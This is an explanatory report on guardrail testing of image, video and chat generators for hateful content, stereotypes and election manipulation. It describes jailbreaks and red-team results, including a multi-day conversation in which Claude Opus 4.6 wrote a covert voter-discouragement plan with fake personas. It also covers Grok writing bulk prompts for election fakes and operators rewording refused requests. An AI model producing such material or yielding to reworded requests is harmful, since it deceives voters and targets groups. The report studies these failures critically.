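These rates are probably a bit high. The first version used a majority vote of three judges, one of which confirmed nearly everything. When Franco switched to five judges and required four to agree, the category's tree-search rate fell from 11.7% to 8.0% on Opus 4.8 and from 10.2% to 8.2% on Fable 5.

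None of the study's subcategories separates sexism from racism, and many insults are neither. The study therefore can't show whether these models resist misogyny better than racial abuse.

The low rate for discriminatory behaviour measures how often a model gave in to someone who wanted to discriminate. It doesn't measure how often a model discriminates when nobody wants it to. Suppose the greeting-card company uses a language model to shortlist illustrators. To test it for bias, someone could submit many pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, one from a cat and one from a dog, and compare the scores. The test wouldn't need a jailbreaking program, because ranking applicants is a permitted task that no guardrail blocks.

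### Hateful pictures, and how far people agree about them

Kharlapenko and colleagues used RISE, their search program for image generators, to look for hateful and dehumanising pictures as well as nudity. The last column corrects the judge's rate for false alarms by multiplying it by precision:

| Product | Requests the judge counted | Judge's precision | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 69.9% | 0.47 | 32.9% |
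| GPT-Image-2 | 51.7% | 0.60 | 31.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 33.6% | 0.63 | 21.3% |

All of these successes came from short jailbreak searches. The team stopped early on DALL·E 3 because the search was succeeding so often, and used only 1,000 pictures on each of the other two. In the main search for nudity, which used 2,500 pictures, GPT-Image-2's guardrails had failed on just 1.5% of requests. They seem to be far better at blocking nudity than sexist or racist content.

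In OpenAI's own test of a later product, ChatGPT Images 2.5, only about 0.4% of hate prompts would have delivered a prohibited picture. This much lower rate may partly reflect real improvement, but some of the gap probably comes from comparing a fixed list of prompts with an adaptive search. The two teams may also have defined "hate" differently, which would be a significant problem for the comparison.

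Three people from the RISE team labelled each of 100 DALL·E 3 pictures, using the same three labels as for nudity. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.24. Kappa shows how much better people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 cat pictures and each marks 25 as ridicule. If they picked at random, they would still agree on about 62 pictures, mostly because both would leave most pictures unmarked. If they agree on 72, kappa is about 0.25, and they chose only 11 of the same pictures as ridicule. The calculation for three people and three labels is longer, but kappa means the same thing. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57.

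Low agreement makes the adjusted rates uncertain, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that. The precision of 0.47 compares the judge with the team's labels, and three other people might well have labelled the pictures differently. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that some of the judge's apparent errors are really ambiguous pictures. A stricter group of labellers would lower the adjusted rate, and a group that also counted borderline pictures would raise it.

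The figures for the two newer products are even less reliable. Only one person labelled the pictures, so agreement between labellers can't be measured, and precision was estimated from 30 flagged pictures per product. Sampling error alone gives a success rate of about 22% to 39% for GPT-Image-2 and 15% to 26% for Nano Banana 2. Because these ranges overlap, the table is poor evidence that Google's product is safer, but it is much better evidence that a search can get hateful pictures from all three products. Even if only a third of the flagged DALL·E 3 requests had truly succeeded, the rate would be 23%.

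The tool used to judge output can completely hide hateful content. The safety checker that comes with the open model Stable Diffusion caught none of the 25 DALL·E 3 pictures that people had labelled as explicitly hateful. Many such detectors look for sexual content, so a team that relied on this one could have reported no hateful images at all.

The RISE team has withheld its written definition of hate to prevent misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from telling how many of the pictures were racist, sexist or hateful towards some other group.

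### Direct requests for hateful video

Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four video generators. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports the number of refusals:

| Generator | Refused | Produced a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 | 40% |
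| Veo 3 (Google) | 10 | 80% |
| Character-3 (Hedra) | 2 | 96% |
| Sora 1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 100% |

ADL's summary, that the tools complied "at least 40% of the time", describes the best of the four. The average was 79%.

Many of these requests took no skill. One asked outright for a scene based on a medieval myth that people have long used to justify killing Jews, and every tool except Sora 2 produced it. Other prompts relied on coded references, such as slogans and names that mean little to outsiders. One contained a deliberate misspelling, a simple jailbreak that people use to get past moderation. ADL does not give separate results for overt, coded and disguised prompts, so the success rate for direct requests alone can't be calculated from its figures.

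Coded prompts don't fit neatly into either group. If extremists wear a certain slogan on their shirts, a request for that shirt is a direct request, however obscure the slogan, because the code is part of the content and not just a way to fool the filter, as a misspelling is. All four tools, for example, animated a child in a shirt that praised a violent criminal network whose name is a number. Sora 2 also added unrequested speech in which the child called the number lucky. The model had apparently treated it as an ordinary number, so training it to refuse hateful requests more firmly would not have helped unless it could also recognize what the number meant.

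The compliance rates are an imperfect basis for ranking the tools. ADL counted only whether a tool refused, though the videos varied in how closely they matched the prompts. Sora 1 produced no sound, for instance, so its video for a prompt with a spoken slogan would have lacked the slogan but still counted as compliance. Sora 2 also had an advantage, because ADL had shared several prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year, and the new version refused several of them. With only 50 prompts, Sora 2's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, though this is much smaller than the gap between Sora 2 and Veo 3.

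The prompts dealt with antisemitism, white supremacy, extremist groups and mass shooters, so the results don't show how these tools would have handled misogyny. Most of what testers know about sexism in pictures and video comes from studies of stereotypes and nudity.

### Stereotypes after neutral requests

To find a stereotype, testers send the same neutral request many times and count who appears.

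*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, made with four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, the share of women was 20 to 46 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. The models underrepresented women in both high-status and low-status jobs. Women make up 48% of American scientists, but men appeared in 82% to 99% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model. Women make up 46% of cleaners, but men appeared in 80% to 92% of those pictures. Even in occupations historically associated with women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. A small comparison on five occupations suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was only slightly less biased.

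Commercial generators can lean heavily in opposite directions. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, the first Nano Banana, for a photorealistic picture of a person. He used four wordings and made 400 pictures with each wording on each product. This is how often the subject was a man:

| Wording | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana |
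|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Across all four wordings, OpenAI's generator drew men 70.6% of the time and Google's drew women 93.7% of the time. Their combined share of women, 61.5%, looks fairly balanced even though neither product was. A tester who used only the word "someone" would have concluded that OpenAI's generator favours women.

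The two products hardly differed on race, with software classifying about 96% of the people in each one's pictures as white. Google's 1,600 pictures included nobody classified as Black or Asian, while OpenAI's included 38 people classified as Black and six as Asian. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male bias in its training data. If so, the racial imbalance remained, but the study offers no direct evidence of what Google did.

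Both image studies used the face-analysis program DeepFace to assign gender, and such programs make mistakes. Balestri cites earlier research in which commercial gender classifiers were wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Errors that large could affect a small difference between two models, but they could hardly make a balanced set of mostly white faces appear 99% male.

Video generators show similar patterns. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), a case study of the first Sora, reports that every secretary in the generated videos was a woman, nurses were overwhelmingly women, and doctors and chief executives were mostly men.

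Counting faces can't show whether a generator presents one group more favourably than another. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tried to measure this with 3,660 short videos. They used CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. For each video, they calculated

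s = average similarity to pleasant videos − average similarity to unpleasant videos

and then compared two groups:

d = (average s for the first group − average s for the second) ÷ standard deviation of s across both

Suppose dog videos have an average s of 0.04 and cat videos 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.03. Then d is 1 in favour of dogs. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large difference.

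| Closer to pleasant videos | Compared with | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| White Americans | Black Americans | 1.13 |
| White men | Black men | 1.41 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |

The gap in pleasantness scores between white and Black Americans was almost as large as the one between musical instruments and weapons. It came from the videos of men, since the difference between white and Black women was small and could have been chance. Women scored as more pleasant than men, a flattering stereotype that can easily coexist with showing every secretary as a woman.

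CLIP may account for some of the racial gap. It also learned from pictures on the internet, and Balestri describes research which found that it applies the word "person" more readily to white and male faces. Sun and colleagues checked their method against human ratings of ten kinds of image and people's judgements of the videos about jobs and awards. These checks support the method in general but don't separate CLIP's bias from Sora's.

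Across 17 occupations, Sora's association of a job with men closely followed the real share of men in it, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for race was 0.83. A correlation shows only that the model's associations roughly track the real differences between jobs, which doesn't rule out exaggeration. A generator that showed only men in any job that is 60% male, and only women in any job that is 60% female, could also score well.

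#### Why stereotypes are hard to remove

*FAIRT2V* (2026) traces demographic bias in a common type of video generator mainly to the text encoder, the part that turns a request into numbers. If the numbers for "nurse" already lean towards "female nurse", the effect builds up because the generator uses those numbers at every step as it turns random noise into a video. When a request stated the person's gender, the generator followed it consistently. It can therefore generate a male nurse, but the user has to notice the bias and ask for one.

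Sun and colleagues tested adding an instruction against bias to every request to Sora. It shifted the results for jobs and awards towards women and Black people, whatever the starting point. This helped where white men had dominated, but Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, and the instruction strengthened those two stereotypes. A company that checked only the results for scientists and chief executives would have missed this problem.

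### Sexualised images of women

Testing for nudity is a poor way to test for sexism. A nude image of an invented person may break a provider's rules without demeaning anyone in particular. A fake picture of a real colleague in her underwear is abuse, but a nudity detector might not flag it. The RISE team's results for female nudity show how well the guardrails enforce a rule against nudity, and the team did not run the same search for men.

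Whether someone needs a jailbreak to generate sexual pictures of real women depends on the product. Until xAI added a block in January 2026, Grok users could get these pictures just by asking, and they did so on a huge scale.

Some models also sexualise women without being asked to. In a 2023 study of Stable Diffusion that Balestri summarises, Ghosh and Caliskan found that the model did this to women from non-Western regions, and that it also tended to make them look alike. A test that scored gender and race separately could miss this overlap of sexism and racism. The likely source is the training data, since image searches for people in general also tend to show women in more objectified ways than men. A filter on finished pictures might block the most explicit results, but a user who wanted an ordinary portrait would still get either a suggestive picture or none.

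### Who decides what is hateful?

People who fight, satirize or teach about hatred often need the same words and pictures as people who spread it. ADL's article shows stills from the videos it condemns because readers need to see what the tools produced. One of ADL's prompts used the greeting that a victim reportedly gave the gunman in the 2019 attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques. The scene would celebrate the killer if it were posted on an extremist forum, but a memorial film could include the same man, building and two-word greeting.

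Providers' exceptions for educational or critical uses are meant for such cases but are hard to apply. The generator receives a request and perhaps a stated purpose, which may be a lie, and it can't control how the clip is used afterwards. A video made for a lesson serves equally well as propaganda once somebody cuts off the teacher's introduction. This is a good argument for strict filters on realistic video, but a weaker one for text, because anyone can already write an insult without a generator.

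ADL wants companies to hire experts in extremist language and keep their filters up to date with coded terms. That would probably catch more propaganda, but many coded terms are also ordinary words and numbers. Blocking them would harm legitimate users, including some in the groups the filters are meant to protect. A Jewish museum needs to explain antisemitic myths, and a woman who reports harassment may need to quote it. A generator that refused every request mentioning Jews would have done better than Sora 2 on many of ADL's prompts, but it would have been useless to most Jewish users.

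Balestri's earlier audits of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash provide some evidence that filters already treat groups differently. They found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content, and violent pictures of men were easier to get than similar pictures of women. This may protect women from some abuse, but it could also make requests about women's health or violence against women more likely to fail than similar requests about men. The summary of those audits doesn't give a rate for such requests.

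The hate tests of Franco, the RISE team and ADL can't show whether a stricter filter would be worth the legitimate requests it blocked, because all three used only requests that the testers considered harmful. A fairer test would pair each hateful request with a legitimate one for nearly the same content. For the card company, one user might want a verse calling cats vermin and another a verse mocking people who call cats vermin. The tester would then report how often the system allowed the hateful requests and how often it blocked the legitimate ones.

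Even that test needs someone to sort the requests, and people disagree most about how to sort them when the bias is subtle. In the Adversarial Nibbler competition, the professional raters confirmed almost none of the stereotypes that participants reported. Testers could publish separate results for different groups of raters, including members of the group that the material targets. A provider would still have to choose whose judgement to follow, but its users could see whose it chose.

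## How readily do they produce material for manipulating elections?

Election material is harder to judge than a hateful picture, which people can sometimes recognise without knowing who made it or why. The same election picture can be used honestly in one setting and deceptively in another. A realistic image of ballots in a bin might be used to train poll workers, but with a caption naming a real polling station, it becomes false evidence of fraud.

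Suppose a cat and a dog are running for mayor, and some of the dog's supporters use the card company's generator to cheat. They could ask for four kinds of material:

- a false claim about voting, such as a card telling cat owners to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday
- fabricated evidence, such as a photo of an official emptying a ballot box into a litter tray
- a fake image of a candidate, such as the cat accepting sardines from a builder who wants a permit
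- a plan for a covert campaign, such as a posting schedule for a hundred invented cats who all say that voting is pointless

A leaflet arguing that the cat would sleep through council meetings is lawful persuasion, even if it is unfair. A cartoon of the cat snoring in the mayor's chair is satire, since nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event. The covert campaign differs from both because it deceives people about who is speaking, even if everything the invented cats post is true.

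Many real campaigns use generators openly or at least lawfully. Nearly half of US states prohibit "materially deceptive" AI content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The study examined the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates and found that those in states with such laws did not produce measurably less AI content than the others. This doesn't show that candidates are breaking the law, because the study measured all AI content and the laws cover only the deceptive kind. Most political deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) may not be manipulative either. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the deepfakes it detected were benign or non-political, and that harmful ones drew only 0.1% of views on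 X. A test that counts every AI-made political picture as a failure will therefore exaggerate the problem.

### False claims about voting

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026 for its study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They presented the chatbots with false claims from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims.

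Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, had expected worse, because chatbots tend to flatter users and often end up agreeing with those who push them. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots still flattered users, often praising their patriotism before explaining why the claim was wrong. This may well persuade a suspicious person better than a blunt correction.

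The details were less reliable. Half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six must have had both. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

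Voters can also get false information by asking an ordinary question. The States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to such questions. CyberScoop reports that in 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained factual errors, some of them about polling places. Follow-up tests in three states in 2026 found no errors, though the true error rate may not be zero. If a system makes no mistakes in 100 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Omissions were common. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time when asked about primary races for governor, and the AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

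These are accidents, whereas someone who wants to mislead voters will ask a chatbot to write the false claim. A chatbot that corrects a conspiracy theory in conversation might still write a leaflet promoting it. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Anthropic models. Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to jailbreak overall but the easiest on misinformation. The misinformation the study tested wasn't limited to elections, so this result doesn't show how readily Fable 5 would write a leaflet with the wrong polling date.

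### Fabricated evidence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran an early test of four image generators in February 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half described voting fraud or intimidation, and half put Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations. The researchers tried each prompt on all four tools, and 41% of the 160 runs produced election disinformation.

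| Tool | Voting | Candidates | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 55% | 0% | 28% |
| All four | 59% | 24% | 41% |

(The 30% and 24% follow from the other figures.)

To count as disinformation, a picture had to match the basic idea of the prompt, and at least two of three researchers had to find it realistic and capable of misleading people. In each run, the researchers tried the plain prompt, then made up to five attempts with reworded versions, and they counted the run as a failure if any attempt produced such a picture. If all six attempts had the same independent chance of producing one, a chance of just over 8% would be enough to produce the 41%. The published rates also combine direct requests with jailbreaks, and only ChatGPT's can be separated. It produced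 no realistic pictures from the plain prompts, so all of its failures came from reworded ones.

Another problem with the measure is that it depends on how well a tool draws as well as on its guardrails. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its rate was 35% because many of its pictures contained obvious errors and the researchers didn't count them.

The tools failed far more often on prompts about voting than on prompts about candidates, probably because a filter can look for a candidate's name, whereas a picture of ballots in a bin needs no name. CCDH notes that the voting pictures did not appear to violate the platforms' policies, although it also concludes that the platforms failed to enforce those policies. Midjourney, for instance, prohibited attempts to influence an election, which is a rule about the user's purpose. One voting prompt asked only for a long queue of voters, which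 is common on election day.

#### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

Two years later, the Brennan Center found much the same weakness, with every media tool it tested producing convincing fakes. The fakes included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a memo on government letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Norden said that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Neither Norden nor Ahmed gives a success rate, so it's impossible to tell whether the tools of 2026 comply more or less often than those of 2024.

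The fakes have become more convincing. According to Norden, garbled lettering would have given many of them away a couple of years earlier, but the new tools wrote believable text. They sometimes also added government seals or real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for.

Some tools refused only in part. Runway drew one scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and another company's tool put the ballots back when asked. A test of Runway alone would have counted the substitution as a success for the guardrail. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, and a faster version then removed the mark. OpenAI had fixed this by October.

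The researchers also tested whether someone could produce fakes in bulk. All the chatbots helped when asked how to request convincing material, but most refused to write 100 ready-made prompts for fake evidence. Grok warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest but wrote the prompts anyway, adding that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden thinks this referred to Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. In later runs Grok wrote the prompts without the remark. Its current acceptable use policy has no clause on elections, so this may not have been a guardrail failure under the company's own rules. It was still the clearest case in the study of a chatbot helping with what it had itself identified as election disinformation.

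In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. The paper's title fits Meta AI better than Gemini, which was already willing to make fakes in the spring. But Gemini had since stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, so people who see its fakes now have one less clue that they aren't real.

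### Why do chatbots do better than image generators?

The Brennan Center asked chatbots whether a claim was true but asked media tools to make a fake. Its results suggest that text guardrails are much stronger than image guardrails, but the different tasks make the comparison less fair. When the researchers asked chatbots for help making fakes, all of them gave advice, and most stopped helping only when asked for 100 prompts. A fairer comparison would be to ask a chatbot to write a news story about a ballot box stuffed with forged votes, and an image generator to illustrate it.

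Even so, part of the gap is probably real. Election conspiracy theories repeat a few themes, such as rigged machines and ballots that appear after the polls close, and a chatbot has plenty of material on why they are false. It might do worse with a new claim about a particular candidate or town. An image generator has a harder task, because a picture of a ballot box contains no claim to check. Its filter has to predict the caption somebody will add later. The filters on finished videos in T2VSafetyBench had the same difficulty with political material.

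Refusing every realistic picture of ballots or polling stations would also block teachers and news illustrators. ChatGPT's cartoons are a sensible compromise, because a cartoon of a stuffed ballot box can still illustrate an article but is useless as evidence. Forged documents are an easier case. A company could refuse these requests outright, because few people have an honest reason to want a realistic memo from a real government agency.

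Viewers also can't rely on chatbots to identify the fakes. When the Brennan Center's researchers gave the fake pictures back to the chatbots, most labeled them authentic, sometimes even when the same chatbot had made them. The results were similar in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring companies to attach data about a picture's origin.

### Fake images of candidates

Tests like CCDH's use a few dozen prompts on one date. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) instead used a program to test three image platforms every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. The program collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not, and the researchers sampled 200 about eight politicians, including Trump, Biden and Kamala Harris. GPT-4o turned each headline into a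 request for a photograph and then reworded it, which gave 400 prompts. Each platform received 7,200 requests in total.

The program measured how the platforms handled the ordinary subjects of political news, from rallies to accusations of scandal, and didn't search for jailbreaks.

| Platform | Requests blocked | Treatment of names in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 17.0% | Removed from about 99% |
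| Stability AI | 14.8% | No sign of removal |
| StarryAI | 0% | No sign of removal |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked requests about equally often, but OpenAI also rewrote every request it accepted. For example, it changed a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail to one for an unnamed white male politician. Of the 7,200 requests sent to OpenAI, only about 60 would have reached the image model with a politician's name still in them, and most of those used "Vance" as an unrelated person's first name. The rewritten requests kept nearly all of the original meaning, so users still got a political picture, but usually not one of the politician they had named.

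Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election. It then began blocking about 64% of requests each week, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets, and stopped two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its published policy. Someone testing Stability AI's guardrails against fake candidates would have found almost none in mid-October and strict ones a week later.

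OpenAI's total changed less from week to week, but its individual decisions were erratic. When it blocked at least one of the two wordings of a headline, it blocked both only about a quarter of the time. Across all the platforms, only three prompts failed in every week of the study. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about the Brennan Center's re-test. Meta AI's apparent decline rests on one document that it refused in April and made in October, which could be chance. The evidence that ChatGPT improved is stronger because it consistently responded with cartoons.

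Greene and colleagues counted blocked and rewritten requests but didn't judge the pictures, so their results don't show how many would have fooled anyone. More blocking isn't necessarily better. A fake photograph of a rally that took place misleads people much less than one of a candidate under arrest, and a platform that blocks both may also be blocking satire.

OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures since 2025, so its guardrail has to check what a politician is doing as well as who it is. *PC²* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for pictures of political leaders in inflammatory scenes. ChatGPT blocked every plain request, but jailbreaks succeeded up to 86% of the time. Strict instructions that stopped every jailbreak also blocked between 22 and 36 of 36 harmless requests, depending on the model. The harmless requests included pictures of leaders holding their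 own country's flag.

Companies may not have to refuse so many harmless requests. Choi and colleagues also tried filtering both the request and the finished picture, which lowered the success rate to about 12%. In a separate check, the picture filter wrongly flagged only one of 207 harmless images of politicians. On Google's Nano Banana Pro, stronger defences against jailbreaks would have made little difference, because plain requests already worked 77% of the time and jailbreaking raised the rate only to 85%.

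### Plans for covert campaigns

A plan to deceive voters is usually text, so it tests text guardrails, which seem to be the strongest. In Franco's study, election interference was one of Opus 4.8's weak points, while the jailbreak success rate on both Fable models was close to zero. Fable 5's low rate could partly be because it often returned nothing, but that is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1, which answered more often. Anthropic may have trained the Fable models specifically against this kind of request, though the study has no direct evidence of that.

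Franco's automated attacks were short, whereas *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for *Transformer*, describes a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 that lasted several days and ran to nearly 50,000 words. The conversation began on an apparently unrelated subject and ended with an 11-page plan for a multimillion-dollar social media operation to discourage Americans from voting in the 2026 midterms. The plan included 135 fake personas, 3,000 further accounts to flood comment sections, staffing requirements and an estimate of the risk of detection.

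The campaign would have relied largely on true statements about the cost of living, aimed at people who were already angry. "That's not disinformation. It's curation," Claude wrote. A fact-checking filter would do little to stop such a campaign, because the deception is in the fake accounts. The harmful request was also spread over a conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time might find nothing wrong with most of the 50,000 words.

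An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's usage policy prohibits election-related abuse, including using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns. The plan is therefore a clear guardrail failure by Anthropic's own rules, but the response doesn't explain why the guardrail failed.

A single case like this proves that a failure is possible, and *Transformer* confirmed this by getting a similar result on a second account. The method's success rate is unknown because the article doesn't report how many conversations failed. The true rate is probably above 20% if the two successes were the only attempts, but around 4% if they came from 50. The effort was also unusual. The tip came from an anonymous source who had jailbroken Claude before, and few users would spend days on a conversation without knowing whether it would work. The document's length also doesn't show that the plan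 would have kept anyone at home on election day.

Requests for material to manipulate elections seem to be rare, at least among those Anthropic can detect. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week contained requests that broke the company's election rules. This kind of analysis could easily miss a request disguised as fiction or spread over several days.

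Anthropic has also tested its models with simulated influence operations that unfold over several messages, and the number of attempts in these tests is known. According to Stokel-Walker, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Opus 4.6, which wrote the voter-discouragement plan, is older than Opus 4.7 and could fail more often. Estimating its failure rate would require running many long conversations with it and reporting both those that produced a plan and those that didn't.

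## Do people who misuse generators need jailbreaks?

Most people who misuse generators don't need jailbreaks, judging by the cases that companies and researchers have documented. Suppose one of the dog's supporters wants to damage the cat's campaign for mayor. She could jailbreak the card generator, but a direct request might also work, or she could run an open model without filters on her own computer. She could also keep every request within the rules, for example by having a chatbot polish an article and then publishing it under an invented journalist's name. For some fakes, an ordinary photo editor would be enough.

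### Seven journalists who didn't exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that the company named Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 and were mainly about international politics and the war with Iran.

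ChatGPT's part in this looks innocent at almost every step. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the operators gave it drafts in English and asked it to assess them against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. It suggested revisions, and the operators then asked for a covering email to the editor. An honest freelancer might make the same requests. The operators also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for one of the invented authors, but a model can't easily detect that the subject is fictitious.

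Neither Mina nor NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions a jailbreak. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) does report that the operators used VPNs to hide their location. Using a VPN this way gets a person an account but doesn't change the guardrails on what the account can produce.

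Ahmed calls the articles "fabricated news stories", which is a little misleading. Mina points out that their arguments weren't necessarily false, and that the deception was about who was making them. Editors had a better chance of catching the fraud than a fact-checking filter did, but they often had no reason to look. A weekly newspaper in Florida received one column through an organisation that had supplied it with material for years, and its publisher didn't check who the author was.

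The placed articles seem to have mattered more than the operation's fake social media activity. The comments its operators generated in English and Persian drew few likes, views or replies. One outlet that ran the placed pieces had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

OpenAI's report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America, whose members used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They told their superiors that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching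 influence operation it has found, according to NPR, but it worked through ordinary impersonation. The operators did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, which were plainly meant to deceive. The news accounts don't say whether ChatGPT refused any of these requests.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about what happened when a model resisted, and describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six.

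| Operation | Main uses of Claude | Refusals described | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that posed as ordinary citizens' opinions | None | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | None | 2 |
| Turkish firm working on Malaysia | Voter targeting, about 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | Several | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group | Impersonating a real activist in live chats | None | 2 |
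| Three Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | None | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams | None | 3 |
| Operation linked to UAE officials | Reports from a fake charity, ghost-written UN testimony | None | 3 |
| Russian-run radio operation, Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | At least one | 4 |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None | Not rated |

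The Malaysian case comes closest to a jailbreak. When Claude recognised a document as material for political defamation and refused to help, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. He was doing by hand the revision that PAIR automates. The operator of the radio operation tried this too, with mixed results. He had Claude score staff partly on their political loyalty, and when Claude objected, he relabelled the criterion in neutral terms and kept it. But Claude also refused to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. He dropped that request and attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so the guardrail prevented the most dangerous version.

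In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude resisted mildly by marking some claims as unverified. The operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A tester who counted only refusals would not have recorded this as resistance.

The operator in Bangladesh seems not to have needed to disguise his requests. He ran a program whose file name began with "fake_news", and each batch produced 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for pictures. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, the output of 100 batches. He rotated through 29 accounts to get round usage limits and avoid detection, so his technical effort went into keeping access to the service rather than jailbreaking the model.

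None of the nine descriptions mentions an automated search for jailbreaks. Most of the operators wanted large amounts of fairly ordinary political text. A chatbot that writes such text for honest users will usually write it for dishonest ones too, so most of these operators didn't need TAP or similar programs.

### What companies can and can't see

Two cases with refusals out of nine don't establish a general rate, because Anthropic chose these operations for being notable, not typical. Its selection could also over- or underrepresent jailbreaks. A refused request leaves a signal that investigators can follow, which would make clumsy jailbreakers easier to catch than people who never provoke a refusal. But a very good jailbreak may get past both the model and the systems that search for misuse.

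AI companies can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, whereas a social media company usually sees only the finished posts. But Anthropic cannot see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to find out. For example, it could match only some of the Russian state-media output to published items, and one of those was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

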